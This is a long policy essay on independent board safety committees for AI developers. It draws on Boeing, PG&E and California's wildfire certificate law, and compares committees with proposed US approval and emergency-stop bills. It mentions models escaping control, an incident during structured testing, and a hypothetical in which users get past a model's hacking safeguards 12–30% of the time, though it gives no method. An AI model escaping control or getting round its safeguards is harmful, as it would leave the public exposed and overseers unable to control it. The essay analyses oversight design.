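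Blue Bell's directors argued that the company had followed food safety regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that this argument failed because following the regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. Directors of an AI developer could face the same problem if their only defence was that the company had published the framework California requires.

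The Boeing case followed two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In both, software acting on a faulty reading from a single sensor kept pushing the aircraft's nose down. Pension funds from New York and Colorado sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf, and in 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim against them (*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, that the audit committee concentrated on financial risks, and that the board did not discuss safety regularly.

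Judges deciding whether to dismiss a case assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and both cases settled before a trial could test them. Even so, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) warned in *Boeing* that independent directors may be personally liable if they fail to oversee a company's core risks.

The duty gives directors a good reason to create a safety committee, but a weaker one to make it effective. The law firm Weil advised boards to also document their oversight in records they can show to shareholders (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). Careful minutes might therefore protect directors even if the committee never delayed a product.

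The duty also protects the company, not its customers. The pension funds sued over the harm to Boeing, and any money they won would go to Boeing.

### Boeing's committee and the settlement

Boeing's board created its Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, five months after the second 737 MAX crash. JD Supra lists the committee among the reforms in the shareholder settlement, although it had already existed for two years by then. Its first chairman, the retired admiral Edmund Giambastiani, had joined the board in 2009, before Boeing launched the MAX. He knew the company well, but he was reviewing a period when he had been a director himself.

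The shareholder lawsuit ended in a settlement, filed in November 2021 and approved the following February. Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action, Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* (2021) states that insurers would pay the company $237.5 million, minus the lawyers' fees. None of the directors had to pay anything (OPB, 2021). The sum was about 1% of the crisis's cost to Boeing, which JD Supra estimates at roughly $22.5 billion. If an AI law relied on directors' fear of being sued, insurance could remove much of that fear.

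Boeing also agreed to change how its board worked. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, by one of the law firms that represented the pension funds, lists the main terms:

- Boeing would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and always have at least three directors with such a background.
- Its bylaws would separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair.
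- The chief aerospace safety officer and the chief compliance officer would have to report to the safety committee.
- An ombudsperson would hear employees' safety concerns for five years.
- Boeing would publish information about its safety programmes.

The reporting requirement was probably the most useful, because it stopped managers from deciding that the committee didn't need to hear from the safety officer. The rule on expertise was looser than it sounds, since an aerospace engineer who had never worked on safety could count towards the three.

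None of these terms lets the committee block a new aircraft or stop deliveries. Its members can question the safety officer and press the board to act, but the settlement does not change who decides on new aircraft and deliveries.

### Employees who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it. It delegates some of this work to Boeing employees, known as unit members, who check designs and test results and grant certain approvals on its behalf. The FAA remains responsible and can take the work back, as it did in 2019 when it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft.

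Delegation lets the FAA use people who know the aircraft in detail. But Boeing pays the unit members' salaries, and a member who refuses to approve something can delay a delivery. The Columbian reports that the settlement created the ombudsperson to handle complaints from these engineers.

The ombudsperson works under the chief aerospace safety officer, and Boeing consults the safety committee before appointing or removing anyone in the post. The ombudsperson must protect employees' confidentiality and meet the committee without management at least once a year. If management isn't dealing with a problem, the ombudsperson can go to the committee at any time. An AI developer could easily give its own ombudsperson the same right. But it should let the committee appoint and remove the ombudsperson, who would otherwise have to report problems with executives to an executive.

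In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, after the member had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. If the allegation is true, the safety committee and the settlement's reforms had not stopped employees from pressuring the people doing the regulator's work.

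The proposed fine equaled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. Earlier penalties were small too. In one of three cases resolved by the FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021), the agency had offered to settle for $3.9 million.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, known as a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, and nobody put back the four bolts that held it in place. They had not recorded opening the plug, so no inspector knew to check it.

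The Aerospace Safety Committee was more than four years old by then. Although no committee of directors could have found the four missing bolts, this one could have dealt with the underlying problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, blamed Boeing for not giving factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that workers had for years failed to follow the procedure for removing parts. A committee that tracked repeated warnings until someone resolved them, as the Davis-Besse case suggests it should, would have had a chance to catch that failure.

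An expert panel set up under a 2020 law began reviewing Boeing's safety culture in 2023, before the door plug accident, and published its review the month after the accident. After more than 250 interviews, the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit members, which made retaliation harder, but managers could still affect their pay and furlough ranking.

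A board committee can easily miss this problem because its members mostly meet senior managers, who were the most likely to think the reforms were working. An AI safety committee should therefore survey staff anonymously as well as interview them.

The FAA responded to the accident by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until Boeing improved its quality controls, and it did not raise the cap until October 2025. The cap gave Boeing a direct financial reason to fix its factory, and the safety committee had no comparable way to put pressure on the company.

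### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about the MAX's software. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain terms. The deal was worth $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In the agreement, the Justice Department listed the new board safety committee among Boeing's remedial measures and recorded that the company had frustrated the investigation for its first six months.

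Boeing received credit for its safety committee when the committee was about 17 months old and had little record to judge. A prosecutor or regulator should ask what an AI developer's safety committee has changed before giving the developer credit for it.

The door plug blew out two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with prosecutors ended. In May 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty. The fine could have reached $487.2 million, according to American Machinist, and an independent monitor would have overseen Boeing's compliance. Federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because diversity policies might affect the choice of monitor.

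The next deal, in 2025, let Boeing avoid a conviction and replaced the monitor, the strongest form of outside supervision in the negotiations, with a consultant. At the government's request, O'Connor dismissed the case in November, almost five years after it began, although he thought the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. A statute that required a monitor after a serious breach would make that supervision harder to negotiate away.

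### PG&E on probation

PG&E supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California. In September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people. A jury convicted the company in 2016 of breaking pipeline safety rules and obstructing the investigation. The judge imposed the maximum fine, which was only $3 million, and five years of probation with a court-appointed monitor.

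Probation let the court set conditions on PG&E's conduct and change them if the company broke the law again. PG&E's board already had a committee whose work included safety. But in November 2018, less than two years into the probation, a worn hook on a PG&E power line failed and started the Camp Fire. The fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

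PG&E's monitor at first concentrated on gas because the company's conviction concerned a gas pipeline. An AI committee created after a cyberattack might spend years on hacking and miss a different danger. The law should let the committee investigate any serious risk, not only the kind that led to its creation.

Judge William Alsup, who by then supervised the probation, added new conditions in 2019. A board committee had to track PG&E's progress on preventing wildfires and report to the full board in writing at least quarterly. He also ordered the directors to visit Paradise and San Bruno. By August the company's Safety and Nuclear Oversight Committee had seven members, all independent directors, most of whom had joined the board that year.

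When the probation ended in January 2022, Alsup called PG&E "a continuing menace to California". By his count, the company had started at least 31 wildfires during the five years, killing 113 people and burning nearly 24,000 buildings. All but a few of the deaths came before the 2019 changes, but the later fires included the Dixie Fire of 2021, which burned almost a million acres after a tree fell on a PG&E line.

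### The regulator's six steps

PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 because of its wildfire liabilities, and it needed the approval of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for its plan to recover. This gave the regulator a chance to impose conditions. In May 2020 it required a board safety committee, directors with relevant skills, and an independent safety monitor to take over some of the work when the court's monitor left. It also adopted a process with six steps for dealing with poor performance:

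1. PG&E must submit a plan to correct the problem and report on its progress.
2. The CPUC oversees the company's management and operations more closely.
3. A third-party monitor joins the company.
4. A chief restructuring officer takes charge of the necessary changes.
5. A receiver takes control of the company.
6. The CPUC reviews PG&E's licence to operate and may revoke it.

If a regulator's only serious penalty is revoking a utility's licence, it may never do so, because millions of people would still need electricity. The lower steps let the CPUC respond before a disaster, without having to prove a crime.

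The California Public Utilities Commission placed PG&E in the first step of its enhanced oversight process in April 2021, after finding that the company had done less than 5% of its extra tree work in 2020 on the 20 power lines with the highest fire risk. PG&E returned to normal oversight in December 2022. It had an independent board safety committee throughout 2020, so the members either did not see this figure or saw it and could not get management to change its priorities. Either is a reason to give a committee its own data and some power to act on it.

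An AI law could use similar steps to decide how much power a committee has. A developer with a good record might only have to respond to its committee's advice in writing. After a serious breach, the committee would gain the power to delay releases, and after a second, the power to veto them. This would give management a reason to follow the committee's advice before the committee could enforce it. However, the first breach might be the catastrophe the law was supposed to prevent.

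### California's certificate

AB 1054, passed in July 2019, applies to California's large private power companies. It makes a safety committee one of seven conditions for a certificate that can save a company a great deal of money after a wildfire, but it does not directly order any company to have a committee.

The conditions are in section 8389 of the Public Utilities Code, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2026. The company must be carrying out an approved wildfire prevention plan and must agree to implement the recommendations of its latest safety culture assessment. Two conditions cover executives' pay, which the company must tie partly to safety. The board must report to regulators on safety and have a safety committee "composed of members with relevant safety experience".

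The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, a state agency known as Energy Safety, issues the certificates. Its *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* explains how a certificate helps a company whose equipment starts a fire. If the company asks the CPUC to let it recover the costs from customers, it is presumed to have acted reasonably unless someone demonstrates otherwise. Without a certificate, the company must show that it acted reasonably. The certificate may also limit how much the company has to repay the state's Wildfire Fund, which helps pay claims, if the CPUC finds that it acted unreasonably.

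Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fire costs the fund $5 billion. Without a certificate, the company has a 60% chance of having to repay all of it, an expected cost of $3 billion. With one, the chance falls to 40% and the repayment is capped at $3 billion, so the expected cost is $1.2 billion. The certificate saves the company $1.8 billion on average if there is a fire. If the chance of such a fire is 2% a year, the certificate is worth $36 million a year:

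annual value = 2% × (60% × $5 billion − 40% × $3 billion) = $36 million

That is more than the roughly $25 million a year that a well-staffed safety committee might cost OpenAI. But a power company can qualify while spending far less. The statute sets no budget for the committee and gives it no staff, no veto and no right to information. It doesn't require the members to be independent, though PG&E's were. A company could comply by appointing a few directors with safety experience who rarely disagreed with management.

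### Reports on the committee's advice

The most useful part of section 8389 for an AI law is its reporting rule. Every quarter, a company must tell its regulators what its board safety committee recommended and summarise what it did about the previous quarter's recommendations. If Energy Safety has reason to doubt a report, it must audit the matter. The state publishes the documents online.

Management therefore cannot quietly ignore the committee's advice. Outsiders can also see whether the committee ever recommends anything difficult, which they cannot see at OpenAI or Anthropic. But members who want to avoid embarrassing the company can give their advice informally and keep it out of the report. Quarterly reports would also be too slow for AI releases.

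The law also requires an independent evaluator to assess each company's safety culture at least every five years. Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 8386.2* bars the company from passing the cost on to its customers. Energy Safety conducts its own assessments every year. An earlier version of section 8389, reproduced by LegalFix, required a company to be in "good standing", but a company could meet that test just by agreeing to implement the findings. The current version no longer uses that phrase but still includes the agreement to implement the findings.

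### A certificate is not proof of safety

Energy Safety must issue a certificate within 90 days if the company has documented that it meets the conditions, though the agency can extend the deadline for good cause. The certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid while a request for the next one is pending. The law provides no way to revoke a certificate, so a company that dissolved its safety committee a week after getting one would apparently keep the benefits until the certificate expired.

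When Energy Safety (2024) certified PG&E, it said the certificate did not mean the company had taken every possible step to prevent wildfires. The agency has since dropped the word "safety" from the certificate's name, which makes the name less likely to mislead people.

Southern California Edison held a certificate in January 2025, when the Eaton Fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles. Edison has acknowledged that its equipment may have started the fire. If it did, the presumption would make it harder to argue that Edison's shareholders should pay, rather than the fund or its customers. Even then, the fire would not prove that the certificate was useless, because a careful company can still start a fire in extreme winds.

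Copying this incentive for AI could also leave victims without compensation. California's presumption mainly determines who pays after a fire, and the certificate does not shield a company from liability to victims. No fund like California's exists for people harmed by AI models, so they would bear the cost if a certificate protected developers from lawsuits. Legislators could avoid this by creating a fund first or by offering certified developers a different benefit, such as lower regulatory fees.

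An AI version should also let the regulator suspend a certificate as soon as a developer stops meeting the conditions. It should require the committee to be independent and able to delay a release, because otherwise developers would receive a valuable benefit for creating a committee that can only advise.

### Did the companies become safer?

Some safety figures are encouraging. No one died in a 737 MAX crash between the aircraft's return to service in late 2020 and the end of 2025. PG&E reported that, on power lines with new safety settings in high-risk areas, its equipment started 68% fewer fires in 2022 than the average for 2018 to 2020.

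But both cases have a more direct explanation than the committee. Boeing rewrote the software that had caused the crashes, and regulators required new pilot training before the MAX could fly again. PG&E's new settings cut the power within a fraction of a second when something touches a line. The company also trimmed trees, buried some lines and switched off others in dangerous winds. Weather also has a large effect on fires, so any prevention programme can appear effective in a wet year.

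The timing also makes the reforms look better than they may be. Companies usually get new safety committees after an exceptionally bad period, and the next few years would probably be less bad even if nothing changed. There is no good comparison group either, because Boeing has only one large Western rival and California's big power companies all have a strong incentive to get the certificate.

The failures are just as hard to interpret, because a committee may have prevented several accidents before the one that became public. Boeing's door plug failure and PG&E's misdirected tree work show that a board committee can exist for months or years while basic problems continue, but they don't show how many problems there would have been without it.

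A researcher could use PG&E's quarterly reports to check whether the committee recommended the new power line settings before management adopted them, or only praised them afterwards. If an AI law required developers to publish the date of each recommendation and what management did in response, researchers could make the same comparison for model releases without waiting for a disaster.

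## Internal committees compared with government approval

Under government approval, developers could not release an AI model to users until a public authority had cleared it. Most of the federal proposals of 2026 would only let the government block models it considered dangerous, and developers could release other models without approval. An independent safety committee could replace either system or work alongside it.

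### What a committee can do better

A committee inside the company can see more than an agency because its staff can read incident logs, talk to engineers and follow a model from early training, while an agency usually starts with the documents a developer sends. But committee members see only what management shows them unless the law gives them rights to information, and a law could give an agency the same rights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give such rights to licensed private verifiers, who could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems.

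The government also knows things that a company doesn't, such as which weapons a hostile state is trying to build. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A committee with few cleared members could misjudge such threats.

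Speed is a stronger argument for committees. Members who have followed a model for months can meet within a day and delay its release that afternoon. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model, and possibly 30 more. Governments can act faster in an emergency, and an order under the FRONTIER Act would take effect as soon as the developer received it. But an official would first have to learn of the danger and then justify the order in writing.

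A committee can decide before a release, when stopping it prevents the most harm. The timing matters most when a model's weights will be published, because no later order can retrieve them. Government approval has the same advantage, so this is an argument against relying on emergency powers but not against approval.

Finally, committees do not need a large public agency, but government approval might not need a very large one either. Suppose six developers each made ten release decisions a year, which was OpenAI's estimated pace in late 2026. If each review took 30 days, the agency would have about five under way at any time (60 × 30 ÷ 365), or ten if each took 60 days. At ten technical people per review, as budgeted earlier, it would need roughly 50 to 100. A government could easily afford them but, like the committees, might struggle to find them.

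### What a government can do better

The main argument for government approval is that a company's committee shares the company's incentives. Even members who own no stock work among people who want to release the model. Having an outside body appoint them and protect them from removal would help, but they would still hear more about lost sales than about the people the model might harm.

Like committee members, regulators may be too strict if they expect blame but no credit. They may also be too lenient if the president wants the industry to grow. Regulators also make honest mistakes and depend on the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the Davis-Besse plant keep running while a hole was forming in its reactor lid, and the Federal Aviation Administration delegated some of its certification work to Boeing employees.

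A committee also cannot stop other companies' releases. If it blocks a model and a competitor releases a similar one a week later, the public faces much of the same danger and the first company loses sales. A statute would give the competitor a committee too, but the public would still be exposed if any one committee approved a dangerous model. Suppose six developers are about to release models with the same dangerous ability, and each committee has a 50% chance of stopping its own company's model. If the committees decide independently, the chance that they stop all six models is under 2% (0.5⁶). A single agency that was no better at spotting the danger, and treated all six models alike, would have a 50% chance of stopping them all.

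By the same arithmetic, committees do better when the models are safe. If each body wrongly stops 10% of safe models, a single agency would hold back all six companies 10% of the time, while six independent committees would almost never all make the same mistake. An agency is therefore better for dangers that spread once any one company releases a model, such as help with making a virus, and committees are better for dangers that depend on how one company built its safeguards. The committees also wouldn't decide entirely alone, because one that published its reasons for stopping a model would alert the other five.

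The remaining objection to internal committees is that three members of a five-person committee could decide how much risk millions of people must accept, and those people could not vote them out. Supporters can reply that a legislature would have created the committee, as legislatures did with research ethics boards, and that the committee restricts only its own company. This is a good answer to the charge that nobody authorised the members, but it is less help to a hospital that badly needs a model the committee has blocked, because the hospital has nobody to complain to.

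But government approval can leave the decision to one person. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to block a model, and would have to consult a new Under Secretary but would not need that official's agreement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions about an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure in the case, and an inquiry does not establish wrongdoing. Still, the inquiry shows why a single official's power over every frontier developer needs limits, since a bad Secretary could mishandle all of their models, while a bad committee could mishandle only its own company's.

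### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

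The word "imminent" in the bill could be read in two ways. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this would let the Secretary act whenever a material chance of disaster exists now, even if the disaster itself might be years away. A court might instead give the word its everyday meaning and expect the harm to be close, which would make it much harder to stop a developer.

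The Secretary would start with a provisional order lasting no more than 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence for the order.

A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. If the final order came on the provisional order's last day, the developer could have to withhold the model for 135 days before the first renewal. The developer could go to court only after the final order, except to bring constitutional claims. The court could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could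 face up to ten years in prison.

None of this amounts to government approval. A developer would have to publish a report on a new model's risks, but could do so when it released the model. The verifier would report at least every six months, so several models could come out between reports. If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but it would have no deadline for reaching that decision.

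The bill also does not require a safety committee. A developer's published framework would have to cover "internal governance practices" and explain how the company reviews its test results before deciding to deploy a model, but the chief executive could still make that decision alone. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. A committee's veto would not be a federal action, so Congress could require a committee with that power without changing this rule.

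A committee would also ask whether a model's risk could be reduced before release, a question the bill leaves out. Under the bill, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. In the earlier example, a model has a 2% chance of a flaw that causes $10 billion of harm. A verifier who multiplied the two would count the risk as $200 million and accept it if the expected benefits were larger. But if a two-week repair would remove most of the risk, a committee could sensibly insist on it even though the model had passed the verifier's test.

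### The other proposals

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a bill that would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) explains that the government could also block certain releases and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

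Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes a threshold similar to the FRONTIER Act's for blocking a release. The draft would also require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators routinely review the models. A developer that asks for regulation may be sincere, but it may also prefer rules that fit its existing practices.

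The American AI Security Act comes closest to government approval. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model before its first release or after a substantial change. They could generally release it only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects developers from a slow agency, but it also means an understaffed agency would let models through unreviewed. Congress could therefore weaken the law by cutting the agency's budget.

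The AI Kill Switch Act would mainly apply to models already in use. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. The bill would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no previous-year earnings, so it might not be covered unless officials treated it as part of an older system. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

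Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and it can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before a release. The power applies to every company that sells in the EU, but a developer could withdraw a model there and keep offering it in the United States.

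| Proposal or law | Who evaluates the model | Who could stop it | Threshold | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer and a licensed verifier | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Hearing, then federal court |
| Senate draft | Not settled | The federal government | The government judges the model unsafe | Federal court |
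| Anthropic's draft | The developer and independent evaluators | The federal government | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None reported |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The federal government, before release | The developer has not followed the NSA's recommendations | None reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, which reports incidents within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident outside testing | None reported |
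| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | European Commission | The Commission considers a restriction necessary and appropriate | EU courts |

The EU's act does not require an independent safety committee, and press accounts of the other American proposals do not mention one. Lawmakers have mostly argued about which outsiders should check developers rather than who inside a company should be able to block a release.

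### Where the bills stood in December

None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz still hopes for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The American AI Security Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were both in House committees, though Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, wanted the House to pass it before the session ended. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

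Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She has published a summary but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change would make it easier for a state to require safety committees, because a developer would struggle to argue that a stricter state rule conflicted with the federal law.

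A divided government may find it easier to agree on committees than on government approval, because six developers have already accepted a version of them in the White House Accord. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. In his executive order of 2 June, President Trump set up voluntary government testing and stated that the order did not authorise mandatory licensing of models. Some Democrats and their allies want to go much further than approval. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public.

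### Ways to combine them

The way to combine internal committees with government approval that creates the least work for the government is to send it only disagreements. British nuclear operators already have to tell their regulator when they reject their safety committee's advice. If AI developers disputed their committee's decision in one release out of ten, six companies making a total of 60 release decisions a year would send the regulator about six cases, few enough to study each one properly. But the regulator would never hear about a dangerous model that both management and the committee approved, so the law should let any two committee members refer a model even if the majority approved it.

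A regulator could also approve the committee's members, much as Britain's nuclear regulator can object to appointments to nuclear operators' safety committees. But a government that wanted faster releases could then reject cautious candidates, so the law should let the regulator object only on grounds of independence or competence, and require it to publish its reasons.

A third design would require the committee's signature on a document that the developer must file. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the risk report on a new model could count as incomplete until the committee had signed it. A developer that released the model anyway could face the bill's daily fines and, more importantly, a court order to comply. The requirement would be weaker if Congress attached it to the bill's annual registration, where the fine is only $10,000 a day, or $600,000 for two months.

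The signature would also work well with an NSA review, because the agency would not spend its 30 days on models that the developer's own committee had rejected.

Letting either the internal committee or a government agency stop a release would catch more flawed models but also block more sound ones. In the earlier veto example, the committee caught half of the flawed models and wrongly stopped 10% of the sound ones, which made its veto worth $78.4 million per model. If an agency with the same record decided independently, the two together would catch 75% of flawed models and wrongly stop 19% of sound ones, and the value would rise to about $110 million per model. If both relied on the same summary from management, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second review would add very little. The agency should therefore run some of its own tests.

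### One disputed release

Suppose a hypothetical developer plans to release a model on day 10. On day 0, outside evaluators report that determined users can get past its safeguards against hacking in 30% of attempts. Management says a new filter has fixed this, but the filter has only reduced the rate to 12%. Once engineers realise this, they will need 28 days to bring it down to 2%. A rival plans to release a model with the same weakness on day 40.

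In a purely internal system, the committee can veto a release and no regulator is involved. The committee holds the release on day 3 and orders a new test, which shows the 12% rate on day 17. It lets 500 vetted security firms use the model from day 20. The engineers finish on day 45, and the general release follows on day 46. But the rival's committee accepts a reassuring summary from its own management, so the public gets a model with the weakness on day 40. The outcome also depends heavily on the first vote. If three of the five members had believed management, the model would have come out on day 10.

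In a purely external system based on the American AI Security Act, the developer submits the model on day 0. Because the agency has other models to test, it does not discover the 12% rate until day 45. The repair takes until day 73. The agency finds the same weakness in the rival's model and requires the same repair, so neither company releases a model with the weakness. But if the agency had missed its day-60 deadline, the developer could have released the model the next day with the 12% rate.

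The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would probably do less here. Nobody would have to approve the model, so it would come out on day 10. The Secretary would then have to decide whether a model whose hacking safeguard fails 12% of the time poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and might reasonably conclude that it does not.

In a combined system, the committee again holds the release on day 3. Management objects, so the next day the committee sends the agency its file, including the evaluators' original report. After the new test, the agency confirms the hold on day 24 and tells the rival to run the same test, 16 days before the rival's launch. If three members had believed management at the start, the other two could have sent the file to the agency, which could have stopped the release before day 10.

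| | Committee alone | Government approval alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First limited release | Day 20 | None | Day 20 |
| General release | Day 46 | Day 73 | Day 46 |
| Rival's model | Comes out with the weakness | Waits for the repair | The agency can hold it until the repair |
| If the committee wrongly approves | Comes out on day 10 | Does not apply | Two members can alert the agency |
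| If the agency is too slow | Does not apply | Comes out on day 61 with the weakness | The committee's hold continues |

Under the combined system, unlike a simple veto, the agency could overrule a committee that was right. If officials gave in to pressure and lifted the hold on day 24, the public would get the model with the 12% failure rate. The law could require the agency to run its own test and publish the results before it lifts a hold. This would slow the appeal, but the agency should be able to manage the testing with only about six disputes a year.
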